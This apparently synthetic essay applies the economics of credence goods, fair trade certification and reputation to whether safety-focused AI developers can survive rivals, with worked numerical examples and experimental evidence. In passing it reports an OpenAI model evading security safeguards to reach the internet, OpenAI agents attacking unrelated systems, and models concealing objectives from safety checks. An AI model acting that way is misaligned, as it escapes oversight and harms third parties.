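# Can safety-focused AI developers survive competition with less cautious rivals?

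## What it means for a safety-focused developer to survive

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far and sells access to them. Individuals pay a monthly subscription for a chatbot or a coding assistant. Businesses buy accounts for their staff, or connect their own software to the model and pay for what they use. In December 2026 the main American frontier developers are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Google DeepMind and xAI. Several Chinese companies are behind them. The gaps are small. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November that the American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong,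 reproduces the passage.

A safety-focused developer is a company that publicly commits to costly precautions beyond what the law and its customers require. The term describes the company's claim about itself, which may be false.

Anthropic claims most insistently to be cautious. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says the company aims to show that one can "build carefully and succeed commercially". *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on November 30 Amodei announced a delay until at least January in pretraining, the long first stage of training, for Anthropic's next model. The company has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). But OpenAI claims caution too. In September it delayed training its most powerful models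 after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet. Lotz notes that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a disadvantage against competitors.

Critics answer that all of these companies race, whatever they say. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Axios that all the labs "succumb to the incentives" and that Anthropic was the most striking case because it had talked so much about safety (*Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public that the company's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that it would not slow down unless the whole industry did. The last point was too strong, because a month later Anthropic delayed a training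 run by six weeks on its own. That delay is still far from what some critics want. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible.

A company can race its rivals and still accept burdens that they refuse, but it is unclear whether it can keep doing so.

### Customer safety and public safety

Customer safety is safety that benefits the buyer. According to *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026), the insurer AIG, one of Anthropic's business customers, reports that underwriting work went eight to ten times faster in an 18-month pilot. An insurer working at that speed needs a model that doesn't invent a claims history, leak an applicant's medical records or obey instructions hidden in an uploaded document. The insurer loses money if the model does any of these things, so it has a selfish reason to pay for one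 that doesn't.

Public safety is safety that mostly benefits people who are not party to the sale. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked multiple accounts whose users had used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons (McPhillips, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*). This protects the possible victims of such a weapon, most of whom have never paid Anthropic anything. The precaution may even make the product a little worse for paying customers, if a harmless question about a virus triggers the filter.

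The difference determines who will pay for a precaution. Suppose, with invented figures, that a precaution costs $100 million and averts $8 billion of expected damage, spread evenly over the world's eight billion people. The precaution is clearly worth having, but if the developer tries to recover the cost from 10,000 business customers, each would have to pay $10,000 for a benefit worth one dollar to each person in the firm. They would get the same benefit if somebody else paid, so a purely self-interested customer would decline. The money would then have to come from buyers with a conscience, investors or employees who accept less than they could get elsewhere, a government, or the developer's own profit margin.

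Some safety work benefits both customers and the public. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and that had nothing to do with their task. Amodei calls this the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. The harm fell on outsiders, but customers also want agents that stick to the job, so customers who pay for obedient agents also make the public somewhat safer. By contrast, hardly any customer is worse served when a developer neglects to block people who want to make weapons.

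### What a bag of coffee can teach

Fair trade coffee has the same split. A shopper learns how the coffee tastes from the first cup, but she can finish the bag without learning whether the grower got a decent price. In that respect coffee is a *credence good*, one whose quality the buyer can't judge even after using it. Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Credence attributes* classes fair trade, organic farming and animal welfare as "public good" credence attributes, and adds that not all credence attributes are public goods. The same is true in AI. An insurer would gladly pay to keep its own data safe but may never discover a leak, so customer safety can be as hard to see as public safety.

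*The Economics of Fair Trade* (Dragusanu, Giovannucci and Nunn, 2014) explains that a market for responsibly produced goods may not exist if buyers can't tell responsible producers from irresponsible ones, even though farmers might be willing to meet a higher standard for a higher price and shoppers might be willing to pay it. A *certified market* addresses this problem by having an outside body vouch for a quality that buyers cannot see. For Fairtrade coffee, an independent company called FLO-CERT inspects the producers and issues a certificate that usually lasts a year. Importers and exporters need certificates as well. In the early 2010s, a Fairtrade buyer had to pay growers at least $1.40 a pound however low the world price fell, plus 20 cents a pound to their cooperative.

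What the shopper pays above the price of comparable coffee without the claim is the *price premium*. In an experiment on eBay that Dragusanu and colleagues describe, it came to 23 percent on average. (The 20 cents to the cooperative also goes by the name of a premium, confusingly. That is a payment further up the chain, and a shopper could pay a large premium at the till while the cooperative got a small one.)

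*Dilution* is the weakening of a standard while its name and reputation stay in use. Fair trade may be an example. In 2012 its American branch left Fairtrade International and set up its own label, Fair Trade USA, largely because it wanted to certify big producers and plantations. Fairtrade International thought certification should generally go to small farmers. The change diluted the standard for shoppers who took "fair trade" to mean small farmers, but perhaps not for those who cared about farm workers of any kind.

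Certified markets have produced three outcomes that matter for AI, and coffee gives a glimpse of each:

- **Premium kept.** Buyers go on paying more, as the eBay bidders did. Whether the producer keeps the extra money is another matter: de Janvry, McIntosh and Sadoulet (2011) found that among Central American coffee cooperatives almost all of the gain drained away.
- **Standard diluted.** The label survives and the requirements behind it loosen.
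- **Sales lost to cheaper rivals.** When researchers working with an American grocery chain raised the price of a cheap fair trade coffee by 9 percent, demand for it fell by 30 percent. Takings from that coffee would have dropped by about a quarter. Demand for a dearer fair trade coffee in the same stores hardly responded to price.

A frontier developer could face any of these outcomes. Its caution might let it charge more or win customers. It might quietly weaken its *safety framework*, the published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them, while keeping the same title. Or it might keep all its commitments and lose customers to a model that is cheaper, more capable or less restrictive.

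### Four meanings of "survive"

Survival can mean at least four things for a safety-focused developer, and a company may achieve some of them but not others.

*Staying solvent* means being able to pay the bills, which Anthropic can do for now. It began trading on November 19, 2026 as a $1.5 trillion company, according to AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026), and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Before that money came in, Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand against some $800 billion of commitments to buy computing power. Even with the new money, the commitments are nearly four times the cash, so the company's solvency depends on future sales.

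*Staying at the frontier* means continuing to train models as capable as the best, or nearly so. A developer can be solvent without this by selling cheaper models a generation old, but for Anthropic that would defeat the purpose. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic said a major reason it exists is that safety research has to use frontier models, because some dangers appear only in large systems and some remedies work only on them. It added that with too much caution, the most careful researchers would only ever work on systems far behind the leading ones. The *cost of caution*, meaning the money, time, sales and capability that a developer gives up because of its precautions, therefore hurts the mission as well as profits. A six-week delay, for example, is about half of a lead of perhaps three months. Dubach thinks Anthropic will most likely remain a real business but lose ground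 in capability to less constrained competitors.

Survival can also mean *keeping the original commitments*. This has to be judged against the promise as first made, since a company that rewrites its policy each year can always claim to comply with the current one. In 2023 Anthropic planned to commit to developing models beyond a certain capability only if they could meet safety standards. By early 2026, Axios reported, its pledge to delay dangerous models held only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

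Anthropic's legal form offers some general protection. It is a *public benefit corporation*, a type of US company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose, which for Anthropic is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board, while the founders together hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz reads the rules as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust. The stated purpose doesn't name any particular precaution, so directors could drop a specific promise and argue in good faith that humanity was better off for it.

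Anthropic's case for existing depends most on survival in the sense of *keeping influence over the industry*. The *race to the top* is the theory that when a careful developer succeeds, rivals adopt its practices to compete for staff, customers and reputation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how this works in hiring. When candidates join because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he says, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. He also concedes that a company has more influence on the others when it leads, but that leading speeds up the whole field.

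A developer's influence on its rivals is hard to establish even when they do change. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have safety frameworks that resemble Anthropic's, but Dubach points out that similar regulatory pressure could have produced all of them. Influence can also outlast the company. A developer that went bankrupt after its rivals had adopted its methods would have failed as a business but partly achieved its aim. A rich company at the frontier that no longer kept its commitments and that nobody had copied would have survived as a business, but not as a safety-focused developer.

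### Where the comparison with coffee is weak

Frontier AI developers differ from coffee growers in that there are very few of them. Some 580,000 producers and workers grew Fairtrade coffee in the early 2010s, and none could move the market alone. The few frontier developers watch one another, and one can take the business another refuses. When Anthropic wouldn't let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours, Axios reported. Having few developers may also make imitation easier, but it makes it harder to survive in a niche. Fair trade coffee was growing quickly in 2009, when it made up 1.8 percent of world coffee exports. A developer with hundreds of billions of dollars of computing power on order probably can't survive on a share that small.

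AI models also change much faster than coffee farms. A one-year certificate makes sense for a farm that will be doing roughly the same thing next harvest, but where rival developers are a few months apart, a model could easily be replaced before its certificate expired. A model may also mislead its inspectors. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning to investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned with its intentions "may decline as a result".

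AI developers also have no agreed certificate to renew. The nearest thing is Amodei's proposal that every frontier developer give outside evaluators employee-level access to check whether it keeps its safety commitments and to report incidents. Amodei writes that Anthropic has adopted this unilaterally and has since begun working with such evaluators. This could show the public whether a company keeps its own promises, but FLO-CERT goes further by holding every coffee producer to a standard that the producer didn't write.

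The weakest point of the comparison, to my mind an outsider's as much as an economist's, is where the harm lands.

Public safety depends on all AI developers, so one developer's caution can't guarantee it. If a careless rival's model helped somebody start an epidemic, the careful developer's customers would fall ill with everyone else. Fair trade coffee is different because each pound sends 20 cents to a cooperative whatever other roasters do, so even small sales do some good.

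The people at risk also have no say in the sale. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that Anthropic's prospectus lists catastrophe, job losses and rogue agents only as things that might cost Anthropic money, and proposes a second document on the harm its products might do to everyone else. Lawsuits and insurance could in principle make the developer pay for that harm, but probably not in the worst cases. Nolan reported that Anthropic itself told investors the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

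## When a more careful and more costly firm can hold its place

A careful firm spends more than a careless one on each thing it sells. To stay in business, it usually has to recover the difference from its customers, who often can't see the extra care they are paying for.

### Quality that buyers can't see

Economists' usual example is the used-car market in Akerlof (1970), *The Market for "Lemons"*, where owners know how good their cars are and buyers don't. Suppose cars are worth anything from nothing to $2,000 to their owners, with every value equally likely, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. Every car ought to change hands. But at a price of $1,000, only people whose cars are worth less than $1,000 to them will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so no buyer who has worked this out will pay $1,000. At $600, the average car on offer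 is worth only $450 to a buyer. At every price, the average car on offer is worth less to a buyer than the price, so nobody trades.

Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes the loss of honest businesses it drives out, as well as the money cheated buyers lose. A developer that tests its models thoroughly faces the same problem if buyers can't distinguish it from one that only claims to. Both get the same price, but the thorough developer spends more. Akerlof's list of remedies includes guarantees, licences and brand names. A brand name helps because disappointed customers can retaliate by not buying from the company again.

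But customers can only retaliate if they notice. They can inspect clothes before buying them and judge a wine by drinking it, but they may never learn the quality of a credence good. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, credit the term to Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*. Car repairs are a standard example. A driver whose car runs again knows that the repair was sufficient but not whether it was necessary, and the garage that diagnoses the fault also sells the repair. Darby and Karni argued that sellers in this position tend to prescribe more than customers need, even when they compete.

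Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, similarly find that some fraud always remains in a formal model with two competing suppliers. They also cite a finding that the general population in the Swiss canton of Ticino had a third more operations than doctors and their relatives did. Whether competition removes the fraud depends on the market, since other economists have found that it can, for instance when customers are all alike and can verify which service they received.

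Under their safety frameworks, frontier developers test their own models and choose the precautions, much as a garage both diagnoses and repairs a car. But a developer pays for the precautions itself, so it has an incentive to find too few problems, whereas a garage has an incentive to find too many.

How much extra a careful developer can charge depends on how likely customers think it is to take the precautions it claims. Suppose, as an invented example, that two AI models are equally capable, but the developer of one takes precautions that cost it $4 per customer per year. A fifth of customers would pay $10 a year extra for a model they knew to be safer for the world, and the rest would pay nothing extra. If the willing fifth think there is a 60 percent chance that the developer really takes the precautions, they will pay up to 0.6 × $10 = $6 extra, which leaves the developer $2 after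 the cost of the precautions. If their belief falls to 40 percent, they will pay only $4 extra, which just covers that cost, even though the precautions have not changed.

The careful developer also gives up most of the market. It would lose $4 on every indifferent customer it served at the ordinary price, so out of a hundred customers it serves only the 20 who care, and earns $40 a year from them. This assumes that precautions cost the same amount for each customer, which is roughly true of a filter that checks each request. But a delayed training run costs the same however many people later use the model. If the precautions came as a single bill of $400, the 20 willing customers could cover only $120 of it. Serving a niche therefore protects a firm much less when its precautions are mostly a fixed cost.

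### What keeps the promise honest

Once customers are paying $6 for something they can't see, the developer could skip the precautions and keep the whole $6. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what would stop a firm from doing this if no court enforced its promise and its managers didn't value honesty for its own sake. They assumed that as soon as a firm cheats one customer, all customers hear about it and never again trust the firm with a purchase they can't check.

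The threat of losing customers isn't enough to keep a firm honest under perfect competition. The price only just covers the cost, so an honest firm makes no profit on future sales and loses nothing when customers leave. It will cheat, customers will expect it to, and nobody will sell the better product. Customers who want honesty have to keep paying more than the product costs to make, a premium Klein and Leffler liken to "protection money". The firm keeps its promise only if the future profits from that premium are worth more than it could gain by cheating.

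In the example, an honest developer earns a profit of $2 per customer every year. At 10 percent interest, this is worth 2/0.1 = $20 today, because $20 in the bank would pay $2 a year forever. A developer that cheats earns $6 a year until customers find out, and after that can only sell an ordinary model at no profit. A dollar a year for five years is worth $3.79 today, so five years of undetected cheating is worth 6 × 3.79 = $22.74. This is more than $20, so the developer cheats. If customers find out after four years, cheating is worth only $19.02, so the developer makes more by staying honest.

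Shapiro's *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980) shows that, in general, the premium must be at least the extra cost of quality multiplied by (1 + *r*)^*n*, where *r* is the interest rate per period and *n* is the number of periods before buyers notice a cut in quality. In the example, the $6 premium is enough if detection takes four years, which requires 4 × 1.1⁴ = $5.86, but not if it takes five, which requires $6.44. The published version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983), notes that the premium also repays the firm for building its reputation.

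Impatience raises the premium a developer needs to stay honest as much as slow detection does. An impatient developer might treat $1.30 next year as worth $1 today, which is an interest rate of 30 percent. It would need a premium of $6.76 to stay honest if it could cheat undetected for just two years.

A firm that cheats often faces some risk of exposure each year rather than a fixed period before it is caught. If that yearly risk is *q*, the condition in Besley and Ghatak (2007), *Retailing public goods*, amounts to a premium of at least the extra cost times (1 + *r*/*q*). In the example, honesty and cheating are equally profitable when the risk is 20 percent. At 10 percent the developer would need a premium of $8, and at 5 percent it would need $12, which is more than the willing customers think safety is worth even when they are certain of getting it. Klein and Leffler allow for this outcome.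 If the price needed to keep a firm honest exceeds what the quality is worth to buyers, nobody supplies it.

Cutbacks in public safety measures are probably the least likely to be exposed. Shapiro gives safety features as an example of something that's hard to detect even after purchase. Reputation can still work when customers judge imperfectly. In *Reputation and Product Quality*, Rogerson (1983) found that better firms end up with more customers because fewer leave dissatisfied. But an insurer would have no reason to be dissatisfied if its AI supplier quietly stopped screening for bioweapons work. Customers would have to learn of the change from an inspector, a leak or a disaster.

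In Klein and Leffler's analysis, a firm also has more to lose by cheating if it expects far more customers next year, or if it has made investments that it can't resell. Anthropic's commitments to buy some $800 billion of computing power might count as such investments, because it would still owe the money if its customers left. But computing power that runs one company's models can usually run another's, so Anthropic could perhaps resell much of it. And the commitments only give Anthropic a reason to keep its promises about public safety if a great many customers would leave when it broke one.

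A known end date, however, removes the firm's incentive to stay honest. In the last period it has no future sales to lose, so it cheats however large the premium is. Customers foresee this and stop paying for quality in that period. The firm then has nothing to lose by cheating in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the present. Honesty can survive if nobody knows when the end will come. But a developer that expected one model to decide the race might act as if it were near its last period, because it would care little about what customers thought afterwards.

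### Paying for everyone else's safety

The example so far assumes that some customers will pay $10 for safety that mostly benefits other people. Besley and Ghatak studied a market in which firms sell an ordinary product together with a contribution to a public good, which people enjoy whether or not they have paid for it. Only some customers care about the public good. In equilibrium, ordinary firms that charge the cost of the product and contribute nothing exist alongside ethical firms that contribute and charge just enough extra to pay for it. Firms can therefore afford such sacrifices under intense competition if enough customers pay for them, contrary to what the economist William Baumol had argued.

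But those customers pay for too little of the public good. Each caring customer wants the firm to spend an extra dollar only if she herself gets at least a dollar's worth of the public good from it, and she ignores the benefit to the others. With a thousand caring customers, a dollar would be well spent even if it gave each of them only a tenth of a cent's worth of safety. Besley and Ghatak show that a higher standard would make everyone better off, but a firm that adopted it could lose its caring customers to a rival offering slightly less of the public good at a slightly lower price. Standards can therefore slip even when no firm lies and every customer is fully informed.

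Competition can also shrink the margin. If a second developer makes an equally believable claim to be careful, the two may bid the premium down from $6 to the $4 that the precautions cost, and at $4 neither has a financial reason to keep its word. Klein and Leffler's solution is that sensible customers refuse to believe a promise of high quality at too low a price, so undercutting doesn't win any sales. But customers would then have to know roughly what the precautions cost, and hardly anyone outside the company knows that for a frontier model.

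A firm can lower the premium it needs to stay honest by inviting inspectors in. For the example developer, raising the yearly risk of exposure from 10 to 20 percent cuts that premium from $8 to $6. Besley and Ghatak's examples of inspection include visits by campaign groups, certification by bodies like the Fairtrade Foundation, and board-level monitoring. Amodei's offer to give outside evaluators employee-level access follows the same logic. But Besley and Ghatak add that if any firm can enter the market freely, competition for entry removes the gains, so firms have a reason to invest in inspection only where there are barriers to entry. Frontier AI should easily meet this condition because training a model costs so much.

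The law could also require every firm to take some precautions. Besley and Ghatak find that ethical firms respond to a small compulsory standard by cutting their own contributions just enough to leave the total unchanged. The main effect is that indifferent customers then pay part of the cost. A sufficiently high standard does raise the total.

Shapiro's analysis gives a better reason to support a legal minimum. If the law required every developer to take half of the $4 worth of precautions, a developer that cheated would save only the other $2, and with four years to detection, a premium of $2.93 would keep the careful developer from cheating. But customers would pay less for the remaining half than for the whole, so the margin might not improve.

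### When carelessness lowers a rival's costs

A company's owners may care about safety themselves and accept lower profits for it. In the example, an owner willing to give up $1 per customer could continue even if belief fell to 30 percent. *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (Shleifer 2004) starts with owners like this and explains why competition makes it harder for them to keep accepting lower profits.

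Shleifer treats ethical conduct as something owners buy more of when they are richer. In one example, a manufacturer hires children because they are cheaper than adults, which lets it lower its prices. Its competitors have to lower theirs too, and their profits fall. Although nobody has become greedier, an owner who hated the idea of employing children may now feel unable to afford to refuse, and if competition is fierce enough, anyone who still refuses will go out of business.

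Investors can create the same pressure. During the technology bubble around 2000, many young companies paid their running costs by selling shares. Those that made their earnings look better could raise money more cheaply, and a company that reported its earnings honestly risked being bought by a competitor with an inflated share price. Frontier developers also depend on outside money to pay for computing power. If investors prefer the faster rival, a careful developer could be in trouble well before it loses any customers.

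Shleifer expects ethical conduct to last longer where firms have *rents*, profits above what full competition would allow. Nike, unlike an anonymous subcontractor, can afford to listen to protesters because its brand lets it charge more. By this reasoning, Google DeepMind, whose parent company has a hugely profitable advertising business, could afford more caution than a company that depends on income from its models, though it might not want to.

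Shleifer doubts that careless firms will eventually suffer for their conduct, because careful firms may not last until public opinion turns, and most people want cheap goods in the meantime. He is optimistic about economic growth, since competition makes societies richer, and richer societies pay more for ethical behaviour and enforce it better. That may be right about child labour, but growth is too slow to be much help to a developer whose rivals are a few months behind.

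The argument applies only where carelessness saves money or brings some other competitive advantage. Safety work that makes a model more reliable for its buyers can pay for itself, and competition may then lead other firms to do it too.

### What a small lag does

The example also assumes that the careful model is as good as the ordinary one. If the precautions delay it or make it refuse some harmless requests, it might be worth $2 a year less to each customer. The fifth of customers willing to pay extra would then pay at most $4 more, which would leave the firm no margin. For someone who gets $200 worth of use out of a model each year, that $2 is only 1 percent of its value.

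If prices are equal, customers who are indifferent to safety will leave over any lag in model quality. Heavy users are hard to keep even when they care about safety. A company that gets $1 million a year of value from a model loses $10,000 a year from a 1 percent lag, and there is no obvious reason for its concern for public safety to grow in proportion to its use.

A lag also makes cheating more tempting, because a developer that secretly drops its precautions can catch up. With a lag worth $1, an honest developer charges $5 extra and keeps $1, which is worth $10 over the long run. A developer that cheats closes the gap, charges $6 extra and keeps all of it, which is worth $10.40 over two years. Without a lag, the developer would stay honest even if it could cheat for four years. Customers probably wouldn't wonder why the model had suddenly improved, because AI models improve so often.

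The table gives the value of each course per willing customer, at 10 percent interest.

| Belief in the claim | Lag, per year | Years until customers find out | Value of honesty | Value of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | none | 4 | $20.0 | $19.0 |
| 60% | none | 5 | $20.0 | $22.7 |
| 70% | none | 5 | $30.0 | $26.5 |
| 60% | $1 | 1 | $10.0 | $5.5 |
| 60% | $1 | 2 | $10.0 | $10.4 |
| 60% | $2 | 1 | $0.0 | $5.5 |

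All of this fits into one condition. A careful developer can hold its place by selling safety, and has a financial reason to remain careful, if

belief × value of safety to the buyer ≥ (extra cost + lag) × (1 + *r*)^*n*.

The interest rate *r* is fairly easy to guess, but the other quantities, including willingness to pay, have to be estimated from evidence. Purchases are better evidence of willingness to pay than surveys. Besley and Ghatak cite British figures in which 83 percent of consumers intended to act ethically regularly, but about 5 percent consistently did. The number of willing buyers matters as much as the amount each will pay, especially when the precautions are a fixed cost.

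Credibility is the share of that sum left after discounting for buyers' doubts. It depends partly on detection time, because customers who realised that a developer could cheat profitably for five years would have little reason to give its promise a 60 percent chance of being kept. To estimate detection time, one would want to know how long developers' broken promises have stayed hidden and who exposed them. The extra cost should include delays and lost sales as well as salaries and computing power, but any missing capability that customers notice should be counted only under the lag. The lag needs a value in money rather than in months, because being three months behind may hardly matter to someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters but might lead a software company to switch its programmers to the better model immediately.

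## Who pays for ethical labels, and who keeps the extra money

The best evidence on what people will pay to benefit strangers comes from shops where researchers changed a label or a price and counted what sold. But the extra money shoppers pay helps a careful producer only if the producer receives it. Coffee roasters, shops and certifiers all take a share before the grower is paid.

### A label in 26 grocery stores

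*Consumer Demand for Fair Trade* (Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira, 2015) describes an experiment with a grocery chain in New England in 2008 and 2009. A 9 percent price rise reduced sales of a cheap fair trade coffee by 30 percent.

The first test changed only the labels. The chain's two best-selling fair trade coffees were a French roast at $11.99 a pound and a blend at $10.99, both sold from bins. For four weeks, half of the stores put a fair trade label on the two bins, while the other half used a label of the same size and colour that named only the brand. Then the stores swapped labels. Sales were about 10 percent higher with the fair trade label, and because the other bins were labelled too, the increase came from the words "Fair Trade" rather than from having a label.

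Some of those sales came from customers switching from other loose coffees. Sales of an extra-dark French roast, the closest substitute, fell by 9 percent, and total sales of loose coffee rose by only 1.6 percent, which could be chance. The two fair trade coffees normally made up about 18 percent of loose coffee sales. Even with a visible label and no extra charge, about four-fifths of loose coffee sales were of other coffees. Most customers probably chose by taste and used the label only to decide between coffees they liked about equally.

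Still, selling 10 percent more at the old price can pay for a cheap label. Fair trade buyers at the time paid cooperatives a premium of 10 cents a pound. A brand whose sales rose from 100 pounds to 110 would pay $11 in premiums, so it would come out ahead if it earned more than $1.10 a pound before the premium. This may be why the chain had charged no more for its fair trade coffees than for similar ones, a practice Hainmueller and colleagues say is common among American coffee retailers.

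In the second test, the stores raised the price of both coffees by $1 and put up a label that linked the higher price to fair trade. The French roast sold as well as before. Sales of the blend fell by 30 percent, and sales of the only other coffee at $10.99 rose by about 16 percent.

In the same stores, a 1 percent change in a coffee's price normally moved its sales by about 4 percent in the opposite direction. An 8 percent rise should therefore have cost the French roast about a third of its sales. The estimate is imprecise, but even the pessimistic end of the researchers' range implies a loss of only about 13 percent. Buyers of the blend were about as sensitive to price as they were without the label. (The normal figures come from week-long price cuts, when shoppers may stock up, so they could exaggerate how sensitive people usually are.)

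At average weekly sales, these results imply that raising both prices would have left a store's revenue from the two coffees almost unchanged, at about $295 instead of $298. Raising only the price of the French roast would have increased it to about $318. An ethical seller does best if it can charge extra only to the customers who will pay it. The researchers couldn't identify those customers, and their comparison of stores in richer and poorer areas was inconclusive.

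### What people say they would pay

Fair trade had little more than 3 percent of the American retail coffee market at the end of the 2000s, but surveys suggest a much larger market for ethical goods. Hainmueller and colleagues cite a 2006 survey in which more than 75 percent of American coffee buyers said they would pay at least 50 cents a pound extra for fair trade, and more than half said they would pay a dollar. In another, from 1999, 76 percent said they would pay $25 for a $20 garment if it was certified as not made in a sweatshop. In a telephone survey of 500 people reported in *Willingness to pay for socially responsible products*, more than half said they would pay at least $5 extra for a $30 shirt made of organic, sustainable or American cotton.

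People tend to give survey answers that make them look good, but some of the gap arises because survey questions compare two products that differ only in their ethics, a choice shoppers hardly ever face. Someone could honestly be willing to pay a dollar more for fair trade and still prefer the Mexican coffee in the next bin. The same will be true of anyone choosing between AI models that differ in speed, price and capability as well as safety.

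Some experiments outside supermarkets have found larger premiums, but they are harder to interpret. In *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, Hiscox, Broukhim and Litwin found that eBay bidders paid a 23 percent premium for fair trade coffee, but auction prices depend on the keenest bidders, who may be willing to pay much more than the average shopper. For *Is There Consumer Demand for Fair Labor Standards?*, Hiscox and Smyth put a fair-labour label on towels and candles in a New York store. According to Dragusanu and colleagues, the label alone raised sales by 10 percent, and when the store also raised prices by 10 to 20 percent, sales rose by 16 to 33 percent. Concern for workers can't explain why people bought more when the price went up, but perhaps they took the higher price as a sign of better quality.

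In 1996 Patagonia, which makes expensive outdoor clothing, replaced conventional cotton with organic cotton in all of its casual clothing. In *Households' Willingness to Pay for "Green" Goods*, Casadesus-Masanell, Crooke and colleagues (2009) found that customers paid significant premiums for the organic garments, even though the organic cotton had no demonstrable benefit for the wearer.

Patagonia's case is closer to an AI developer's position than a labelled bin of coffee is, because Patagonia stopped selling the conventional version, and a developer that trains one model carefully sells that model to everybody. Patagonia's customers could have switched to other brands, but evidently enough of them stayed. However, they were already paying high prices for its clothes, so Patagonia's success is weak evidence of how a cheaper brand would have done.

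### Paying to spare a third person

Some people also buy fair trade coffee because they like it or enjoy being seen with it. In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015) removed these motives by building a laboratory market in which the only reason to pay more was to avoid harming somebody else.

In the Swiss sessions, which Bartling and Weber (2013) reported in an earlier version, each market had six sellers, five buyers and five bystanders. Every product was worth 50 points to its buyer. An "unfair" product cost the seller nothing to make but took 60 points from a bystander, while a "fair" one cost 10 points to make and harmed nobody. Ten points were worth 2.50 Swiss francs, so the harm came to 15 francs. In each of 24 rounds, sellers chose which product to offer and at what price, and buyers took turns choosing among the offers. If everyone had cared only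 about money, they would have traded only the unfair product.

Forty-four percent of purchases were of the fair product, and that share held steady after the first few rounds. Its price premium rose from 2.7 points in the first six rounds to 4.8 in the last six. Since the fair product cost 10 points more to make, by the end buyers were paying about half of the extra cost, and sellers were giving up about 5 points of profit on each sale.

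Adding two more sellers lowered prices but didn't drive out fair products. Their share rose from 44 to 54 percent, although the difference could be due to chance. Bartling and Weber suggest that buyers who were getting a better deal were more willing to pay to prevent harm. This weighs against Shleifer's argument that competition makes ethics unaffordable, because competition that cuts sellers' profits also leaves their customers with more money.

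In some sessions of the experiment, buyers saw only prices unless they asked which products were harmful. They asked 73 percent of the time when asking was free and 42 percent of the time when it cost one point. In both cases, about 40 percent of purchases were still fair, mostly because those who asked tended to buy the fair product. The fee therefore mainly deterred buyers who wouldn't have acted on the answer.

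These results are encouraging for a careful firm, but the experiment was easier on sellers than a real market would be. Everyone began each round with 100 points regardless of earlier rounds, and the researchers paid for one round picked at random, so a seller who earned less than the others couldn't go bankrupt or lose an investor. By the condition in the previous section, a premium that covers half of the extra cost is not enough, and the fair sellers stayed fair only because some of them were willing to make up the rest.

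The harm was also certain, fell on one particular person and was six times as large as the cost of preventing it. A customer who picks a less careful AI developer raises the risk of a catastrophe only slightly, and nobody can identify the victim. The share of customers who would pay to avoid that small increase in risk is probably well below 44 percent.

The share also varies from place to place. The science news service idw reports that earlier studies found less socially responsible market behaviour in China than in Switzerland. In newer experiments, fair trading rose in both countries after participants discussed the issue, except where they could avoid the discussion.

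### Most of the premium stays near the till

Naegele (2020), in *Where Does the Fair Trade Money Go?*, estimates that American supermarket shoppers pay about $1.50 more per pound for fair trade coffee. The grocery chain in New England had charged nothing extra, so premiums evidently vary a lot between shops. According to Naegele, most of the $1.50 adds to the roaster's profit, while the shop makes less on a pound of fair trade coffee than on a pound of conventional coffee. The cooperative's 20-cent premium would be 13 percent of the extra $1.50.

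Durevall (2015), in *Are Fairtrade Prices Fair?*, notes that several other studies also found that most of the extra money stays with companies in the consumer countries. Using data on 185 products in Sweden, Durevall points out that the split depends on how much more fair trade coffee costs to produce. If a roaster has to spend a good deal more to buy it, process it and keep it separate, some of the apparent profit only covers those extra costs.

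This is mildly good news for a careful firm that sells directly to the public. The company whose name is on the packet seems best placed to keep a premium, while farmers are in a weaker position, partly because there are too many of them. A frontier developer both makes the product and sells it under its own name.

### How over-certification eats the farmer's share

A fair trade certificate lets a cooperative sell at fair trade prices, but it doesn't guarantee a buyer. Since 2004, cooperatives have had to pay for the certificate themselves. De Janvry, McIntosh and Sadoulet (2014), in *Fair Trade and Free Entry*, worked out what happens when any cooperative of small growers that meets the standard can join.

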